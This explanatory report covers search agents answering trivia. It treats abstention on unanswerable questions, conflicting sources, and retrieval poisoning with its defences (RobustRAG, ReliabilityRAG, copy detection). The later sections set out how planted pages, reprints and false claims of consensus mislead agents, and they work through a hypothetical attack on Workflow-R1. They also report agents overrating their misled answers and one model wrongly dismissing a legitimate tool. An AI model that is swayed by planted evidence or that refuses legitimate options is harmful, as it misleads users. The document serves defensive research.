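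Much of the fall in abstention comes from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, whose abstention rate fell from 60.8% without search to 27.5% with it. The average rate for the other eight models fell by only 2.5 points, from 52.7% to 50.2%, and Kimi K2 abstained slightly more often with search. Search therefore reduced abstention only modestly in most of these models. A larger problem is that they answered about half of the unanswerable questions even without search.

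The cost of searching can rise long after the benefits stop. Xie and colleagues measure this with tokens per correctness (TPC), the total cost of all responses divided by the number of correct ones. An abstention counts as correct if the question is unanswerable. The cost of one response is

cost = g + 0.25x + 500s

where g is the number of tokens the model writes, x the number it reads and s the number of searches. The weights reflect typical prices. Suppose an agent writes 200 tokens, reads 400 and searches once for each question. Its cost per question is 200 + 100 + 500, or 800. If it gets 60% of the questions right, its TPC is 800/0.6, or about 1,330. If it searches three times, reads 1,200 tokens and still gets 60% right, its TPC rises to about 3,330.

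When Xie and colleagues raised o4-mini's search limit from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions peaked at about seven searches and then levelled off, while abstention kept getting worse and TPC kept rising. Raising reasoning effort from low to high had a similar effect. Accuracy on answerable questions rose from 74.1% to 74.6%, abstention fell from 46.6% to 45.4%, and TPC nearly tripled.

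TPC treats a wrong answer and an unnecessary abstention the same way, since neither is correct. It therefore measures wasted computation better than it measures the harm from confident errors.

Poor search results mainly made the models do more work. Xie and colleagues compared an up-to-date copy of Wikipedia with a noisy collection of web pages that excluded Wikipedia. TPC was 3.6 times as high with the noisy collection, but average accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 71.4% to 70.1%, and abstention stayed at about 50%. Live web search gave the highest accuracy, 72.3%, and the lowest abstention, 46.5%. The web contains more answers, including plausible answers to unanswerable questions.

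### Evidence that no answer exists

A page stating that tigers give birth to live young should stop an agent from looking for the number of eggs they lay. Xie and colleagues call such a page negative evidence. They had a language model sort the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none.

| Documents found | Abstention, range across six models |
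|---|---|
| only documents that seemed to support an answer | 16% to 20% |
| at least as many supporting as negative documents | 36% to 57% |
| more negative than supporting documents | 72% to 84% |
| only negative documents | 89% to 99% |

Negative documents made up only 13% to 22% of what the models retrieved for these questions. People seldom write pages about what nobody knows, so an agent can easily mistake an unanswerable question for one that needs another search.

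The table doesn't prove that negative documents cause abstention, because questions with obvious false premises may attract more of them and be easier to recognise. To test the effect directly, the researchers added ten artificial negative documents per question to the search collection. Abstention rose by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search tool ranked many of these documents too low for the models to see them.

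Changing the instructions worked better. Telling the models that they could abstain raised correct abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered TPC by about a quarter, but accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points. Adding examples of good abstentions raised correct abstention to 63.4%, with a 1.8-point drop in accuracy on answerable questions. Workflow-R1's prompt does not tell its controller that it can abstain.

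Earlier questions in a conversation also influence whether a model abstains. Xie and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini by putting up to eight other questions before an unanswerable one. When the earlier questions were answerable or mixed, the model abstained less often as the conversation grew. When they were all unanswerable, it abstained about as often or slightly more. The model seems to continue the pattern of the conversation. The experiment doesn't test whether turns within one Workflow-R1 attempt, which all concern the same question, have a similar effect.

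### Recognising a conflict and resolving it

Current models are good at noticing that sources disagree. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on 2,293 claims, each with a set of documents. The model labeled each document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. A claim was in conflict if at least one document supported it and at least one contradicted it. The model correctly judged whether a claim was in conflict 93.5% of the time.

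Explaining a conflict is harder. Cattan and colleagues gave models a list of possible relationships between sources and asked which one applied. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose correctly 65.3% of the time. Each relationship calls for a different response. If some sources are outdated, the model should give the latest answer, but if experts disagree, it should describe the disagreement. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched on, responded appropriately.

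| Relationship between sources | Ordinary prompt | Model names the type first | Researchers supply the type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Different but compatible answers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated or false information | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

Nearly all the benefit of naming the type came from questions on which opinions or research findings differ. Trivia questions mostly belong to the other types, where the extra step had little effect or made results slightly worse. On questions with a single correct answer, the model's response included that answer 90.8% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 89.0% when it named the type first.

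Including the correct answer is also easier than choosing it. One response to the *Prison Break* question gave 4 April as the premiere and 30 May as the release date. The response contained the accepted answer, but a trivia agent would have to choose one date.

Some search results conflict because the question is ambiguous. "Who has the biggest airport?" could mean King Fahd International Airport in Saudi Arabia, which covers the most land, or Atlanta's airport, which has the most passengers. Cattan and colleagues count a response that names only King Fahd as inadequate. A trivia test with one accepted answer would count that response as correct if the question writer meant land area.

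Prompts that simply call for caution have little effect. Liu and colleagues had three models write reports from 100 sets of documents that disagreed on controversial topics. Under the basic prompt, between 51% and 54% of the claims in the reports were supported by some sources and contradicted by others. A lower share is better, because a properly qualified claim should agree with both sets of sources. Telling the models to hedge and acknowledge disagreement lowered the share by only one to two percentage points, and more detailed instructions raised it for one model, Qwen3-32B.

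Specific feedback worked better. Liu and colleagues tested it on two-option TruthfulQA questions. Each model answered using ten Google results, identified conflicts between its answer and the documents, and then answered again with that information. The table covers only questions where the model found a conflict.

| Model | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 37 of 50 | 5 of 171 |
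| GPT-4.1 mini | 16 of 43 | 8 of 207 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 25 of 39 | 7 of 182 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 of 41 | 3 of 184 |

All four models changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong, which many reviewers without sources fail to do. The format helps because there are only two possible answers, so a model that abandons the wrong one is left with the right one. Some of the gain came from a better prompt. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on the full test rose from 84.9% to 86.8% with instructions to use the evidence carefully, and to 89.0% with the conflict feedback.

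The feedback can still lead a model to a popular mistake. When asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, one model first gave the accepted answer, that only importing and selling it are illegal. It then changed its answer to match several search results that described chewing it as an offence too.

### Voting on conflicting Google snippets

In *Multi-LLM Verification for Question Answering under Conflicting Contexts*, Rakshit and Flanigan (2025) tested a situation closer to a trivia agent's. They used 813 questions with Google snippets, and for about a quarter of the questions, the snippets supported different answers. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4 each answered every question and explained the answer. They then compared a majority vote with a verifier, a model that read the question, the snippets and the three answers. They scored the results by exact match.

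| Method | Conflicting snippets | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without snippets | 23.2% | 34.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.5% | 57.8% |
| Claude 4 | 43.5% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.4% | 60.4% |
| Majority of the three | 44.4% | 60.4% |
| Claude 4 as verifier | 48.8% | 62.9% |

Even conflicting snippets helped GPT-4o, whose score on those questions rose by 19 points when it could read them. Conflict still seems to make a question harder, though GPT-4o also scored lower on these questions than on others without snippets, which suggests that they were harder anyway.

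On the conflicting set, the verifier answered about nine more questions correctly than the vote did. It resembles ScEnsemble, except that it could read the snippets and could write a new answer if it found all three candidates unsatisfactory. Using different models also mattered. When DeepSeek-R1 checked its own candidate answers, its overall score rose only from 56.3% to 56.5%, and a second round of checking lowered it to 56.1%.

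The majority-vote result is less informative than it looks, because its scores match DeepSeek-R1's to the last digit and stay the same when the verifiers' answers are added to the vote. That would be very unlikely if the three models had equal influence. Perhaps the program usually fell back on DeepSeek-R1's answer. If so, the test shows the value of a verifier but provides little evidence about voting.

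Counting snippets would be risky because the most frequent statement can address a different question from the one asked. Asked where the surname Tavarez comes from, the models answered "Portugal and Spain", "the Dominican Republic" and "Spain". The snippets most often stated that the name is found mainly in the Dominican Republic, and only a few discussed its origin.

### Training a model to judge its documents

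Small models can learn to make these judgments more reliably. In *From Evidence to Judgment*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained four models to write down three things in order. The model first labels each document as supporting an answer, partly supporting one or irrelevant. It then names the relationship between the documents, using Cattan and colleagues' types. Finally, it gives an answer with citations, or declines if the evidence is insufficient.

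The researchers tested the models on 736 new questions, 128 of which had documents that couldn't support an answer. They scored the decision to decline by the harmonic mean of the share of a model's refusals that were justified and the share of unanswerable questions it declined. Without training, no model scored above 0.429 with any of the three prompts. After training on 862 examples, every model scored at least 0.826. Training on both the written judgments and the final answers worked better than training on the final answers alone.

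This finding is directly relevant to Workflow-R1, whose controller and executor, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, were two of the four models tested. Prompting alone did not make them decline reliably, but a modest amount of training did. The improvement may be smaller on real searches, because the test's unanswerable questions came from the same earlier collection as some of the training examples. The models may partly have learned what that collection's questions look like.

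## What happens when someone plants the evidence?

Search results usually conflict by accident, because a page is old or answers a slightly different question. People can also publish false pages for search agents to find and repeat. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tried this with a harmless claim, posting a ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs on a personal website. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then described Germain as a talented hot dog eater, according to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*. Futurism reports that Anthropic's Claude was not fooled.

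In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain points out that a search engine at least shows where a boast comes from. A reader who finds it on the journalist's own website can discount it, but a chatbot's summary may leave out the source.

### Why obscure questions are exposed

Germain's topic was easy to dominate because, as Gizmodo notes, almost nobody searches for it. The same weakness appeared in early research on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches texts from a database and a model answers from them. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) reports that five false texts per question, added to a database of millions, produced the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time. The database's size gave little protection because the model read only the few texts the search returned.

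*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) adds that this kind of attack works only if the planted texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. In the pineapple attempt, three results from the second search linked Manuel Noriega to the nickname, so an attacker would have needed at least four false pages. If only one page on the web answers a question, two false pages are enough.

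Model memory is also weakest on obscure subjects, so Workflow-R1's executor could seldom contradict a false page about one of them.

### Copies that look like separate support

One false page can become several if other sites reprint it, as happens with ordinary news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) matched 18.9% of 200,000 news articles to a near-copy from another outlet. Most of the genuine copies were news-agency stories or articles shared within a media group.

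They then tested whether language models treat copies as separate confirmations. The models judged 80 false claims about invented people, so they could not check the claims against anything learned in training. The table shows how often the models accepted a claim as true.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three differently worded reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they share one source |
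|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Repeating a report adds no information, so three identical reports should persuade a model no more than one does. Llama and phi4 were much more persuaded by three. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, which could be chance. But it accepted every claim that came in three different wordings, even though different wording doesn't show that anyone checked the facts separately.

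The note about a shared source didn't significantly help Llama or phi4, and Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to it. Gemini accepted none of the claims, though it would have accepted about 64% if it had counted the three copies as one report. It also rejected true claims about invented people.

The number of outlets mattered as well as the number of reports. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%.

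### How often planted pages mislead search agents

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models by putting invented pages among real search results. The 44 tasks asked for recommendations in health, finance, law and consumer technology. An attack succeeded if the agent recommended the product or service that the invented pages promoted. The table shows six of the models.

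| Model | All attacks | Three pages that agree | A false authority and two pages that cite it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 72.7% | 65.9% |

With Gemini 3 Flash, raising the number of different sources from one to three increased the success rate from 39% to 77%. Repeating a single source had almost no effect. This fits Llama's response to copies from one outlet and suggests that sources that look different can be more persuasive than one source repeated.

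The two safest models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. Claude flagged the invented pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the other pages. GPT-5.4 mini searched little, which suggests that it relied on memory, and memory would protect it less on obscure trivia. In a related task, the models recommended add-ons for an agent program called OpenClaw. GPT-5.4 mini recommended an invented add-on in all ten attacked cases. Claude never did, but it wrongly dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons in eight of the ten cases that had no planted pages.

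A single page can also mislead an agent. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) added one unreliable page to real search results in 300 test cases covering misinformation, advertising, bias, harmful advice and hidden instructions. GPT-4.1 mini produced the unsafe output 90.5% of the time when it was given the results of one search, 77.8% when it could make up to three searches, and 57.4% in a system built for longer research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 4.6% of the time when it could choose its searches. The high rates are partly because the researchers kept only cases in which the page had already misled a small model, Qwen3-8B.

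The attack succeeded less often when the agent searched more. When Dong and colleagues forced GPT-4.1 mini to make three searches, the attack succeeded 49.9% of the time, and with nine searches the rate fell to 36.7%. When the model could decide how many searches to make, it often stopped early, and the rate stayed at about 74% even with a limit of nine. But the unreliable page appeared only in the first search, and every later search returned real results. On an obscure question, the same false page might come back each time.

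Warnings in the prompt gave limited protection. Chen and colleagues told three models to examine and compare sources, which lowered the attack's success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7. Neither test included the strongest models of late 2026.

Planted pages can mislead an agent even when they are true. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added accurate documents that answered a slightly different question, and answer accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by up to 17.3. To prevent this, an agent has to check that each page answers the question it was asked, as well as whether the page is true.

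### A planted claim in Workflow-R1

The table shows what to expect if someone publishes several pages that credit Patrice Leconte with directing *The Accompanist*. Its contents are inferred from Workflow-R1's design, not from an experiment with planted pages.

| Step | What could expose the claim | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Search | a result that names Claude Miller | false pages may fill most of the four or five results |
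| Controller's next turn | a second search for the film's credits | the snippets agree, and the controller can't open the pages |
| Review | the executor's memory of Miller | the executor may not remember him, and it receives no snippets |
| ScEnsemble | Miller's name among the candidates | the controller may have no reason to include him |

Leconte would be an especially effective false answer to plant because the executor had already named him from memory in the published transcript. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt an outside error more often when it matches a wrong answer they already find plausible. The reviewer could then approve the name, leaving the controller with search results and a review that seemed to agree.

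Using several reviewers wouldn't necessarily help. In examples from *JuryProbe* (2026), three judges without sources all accepted claims with one altered detail, such as a release date of 14 July 2013 instead of 12 July for the film *Pacific Rim*. All three rejected the claims once they had a trusted reference. But giving Review the search results would help it accept unfamiliar true answers and could also make it accept planted ones, so it would need evidence from outside those results.

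If the executor did remember Miller, Review would reject Leconte. The controller would then face a conflict between a reviewer and several snippets, as in the pineapple attempt, where the snippets were right. This time the snippets would be wrong, and a controller that had learned to trust snippets over reviewers would repeat the false claim.

ScEnsemble's list contains each answer only once, so ten planted pages give Leconte no more weight than one would. This advantage is accidental, and it helps only if Miller is on the list too.

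Asking a misled agent to rate its own answer may not reveal that it was misled. On consumer technology tasks where the attack succeeded, Chen and colleagues had each model rate the credibility of its own answer from 0 to 1. The average was 0.61, compared with 0.30 from a separate model that read only the question and the answer.

### When a prompt claims that others agree

A false claim of consensus can mislead a model even though it adds no evidence. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Shehata and Li (2026) gave models log entries and asked them to follow three linked facts to the correct identifier. Every prompt also contained a wrong identifier, presented as a preliminary guess. Some prompts named other AI models as auditors and claimed that they had unanimously agreed on the wrong identifier.

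The researchers placed the task in background text from three sets of problems. The table shows accuracy with no auditors, then with two auditors who supposedly agreed.

| Model | General assistant tasks (GAIA) | Software problems (SWE-bench) | Conversations (Multi-Challenge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% → 43% | 100% → 23% | 98% → 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% → 59% | 100% → 83% | 87% → 59% |
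| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 52% → 50% |

The wrong identifier was always present, so it can't explain the drops by itself. Naming one auditor, without any claim of agreement, changed accuracy by at most four points in eight of the nine comparisons. In the ninth, it cut GPT-5.4's accuracy on the conversations from 98% to 25%. Larger groups weren't reliably more persuasive. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the software problems was higher with five auditors, at 37%, than with two.

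No auditors took part in Shehata and Li's tests, in which a single model read a statement about other models. They argue that this differs little from a real group, where an agent also receives its peers' views as text. But real peers can give reasons, disagree or change their answers. The statement was also part of the task's own prompt, and a model might trust it less on an unfamiliar web page. Actual wrong answers from peers can have a similar effect in debates between models. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), the rate of false answers on TruthfulQA rose from 14.2% to 32.6% after a model read only wrong responses from others.

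### Answering from each page separately

When a model reads all the search results together, one planted page can influence how it interprets the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a method that prevents this by having the model answer from each page separately and then combining the answers.

1. The program gives the model the question and one page, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the page doesn't help.
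2. It repeats this for every page, starting afresh each time.
3. It discards the "I don't know" replies and chooses the most common remaining answer.

Each planted page can now add only one vote to a wrong answer, and it can't change the answers from other pages. The right answer is therefore certain to win if its lead among the genuine pages is larger than the number of planted pages.

Suppose a search for the director of *The Accompanist* returns ten pages, three of them planted. Of the seven genuine pages, five lead the model to answer Miller, one leads it to answer Leconte by mistake, and one doesn't help. Miller's four-vote lead is larger than the number of planted pages, so even if all three support Leconte, Miller wins by five votes to four.

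If six of the ten pages are planted, Leconte can win by six votes to four even if all four genuine pages support Miller. The vote then makes the planted answer look well supported.

The guarantee depends on how many genuine pages contain the answer, not on the total number of pages. If three pages are planted and only two of the seven genuine ones name the director, Miller loses by three votes to two. The method can therefore fail on an obscure question even when most of the results are genuine. The guarantee also assumes that the model reads the genuine pages correctly and that a single page can answer the question. Comparing two directors' dates of death would usually require several pages, so Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into parts and voting on each one.

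On open questions, different wordings of the right answer can split the vote, so one version of RobustRAG counts keywords instead. It keeps keywords that appear in enough of the separate answers, and the model writes a final answer from them without rereading the pages. With ten usable answers and the researchers' settings for short answers, a keyword has to appear in at least two of them, so an attacker needs two planted pages to get a new name onto the list.

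Xiang and colleagues tested the keyword version of RobustRAG with Mistral 7B on 100 questions about recent news, using ten Google results per question. Without an attack, RobustRAG scored 71%, and a model that read all the pages together scored 69%. With one planted page of false information, RobustRAG scored 72%, while the model that read the pages together fell to 16%. RobustRAG's guaranteed score was much lower, at 38%, because it counts only questions on which no possible planted page could cause a wrong answer. The guaranteed score fell to zero when five of the ten pages were planted.

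*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also gets a separate answer from each page, but then uses a second model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It keeps the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict each other, preferring higher-ranked pages if groups tie in size. The answering model then reads those pages together, so it can use details that keywords would lose.

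If contradiction tests were perfect and all the genuine pages agreed, this method would exclude every planted page as long as fewer than half the pages were planted. For imperfect tests, the researchers' proof assumes that error rates are low, that there are many pages and that at most a fifth of them are planted, so it does not cover a case where three pages out of ten are planted.

In a test of ReliabilityRAG, GPT-4o mini answered questions from Natural Questions with one planted page containing instructions to the model among its search results. When that page ranked first, the ordinary method's accuracy fell from 66.6% to 31.2%, while ReliabilityRAG's fell from 66.0% to 59.6%. Ranking is a useful sign of reliability on popular subjects, where many sites compete for the top places, but a poor one on subjects like hot-dog-eating journalists, where a new page has little competition.

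### Checking whether sources are independent

Both methods count pages, so an attacker can gain votes by publishing more. Grouping copies before the vote would reduce this advantage. If the six planted pages about Leconte were copies of one text, they would count as one vote, and Miller would win four to one. But if the four genuine pages had all copied a single film database, they would also count as one, and the vote would be tied. The tie would be accurate, because the agent would have only two sources that disagreed.

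Metales and colleagues tested two ways to find copies, one of which compares sequences of five words. That method linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of the articles that three language models had reworded. At 92%, the chance of missing at least one of ten reprints is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, and each missed reprint looks like a new source.

The second method checks whether a later report adds names, dates, numbers or quotations:

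novelty = (items in the later report that are missing from the earlier one) / (all items in the later report)

The later report is marked as a copy if its novelty, the share of its items that are new, is below 0.4. A report with ten items, two of them new, has a novelty of 0.2. This test caught 91% of the articles that phi4 had reworded, and 74% when phi4 also added invented details. It wrongly marked one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it caught 17% of pairs in which the outlets wrote their own versions from the same source, because journalists usually add details.

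The researchers then inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and showed phi4 only one report from each group of copies. The share of false claims it accepted fell from 57–67% to 9% for direct copies, 14% for reworded copies and 34% for copies with invented details.

Neither method can detect when two sources agree in advance to make the same false claim and then write about it separately. In a simulated news stream, phi4 accepted 60% of such claims whether or not the program grouped copied reports, because these reports were not copies.
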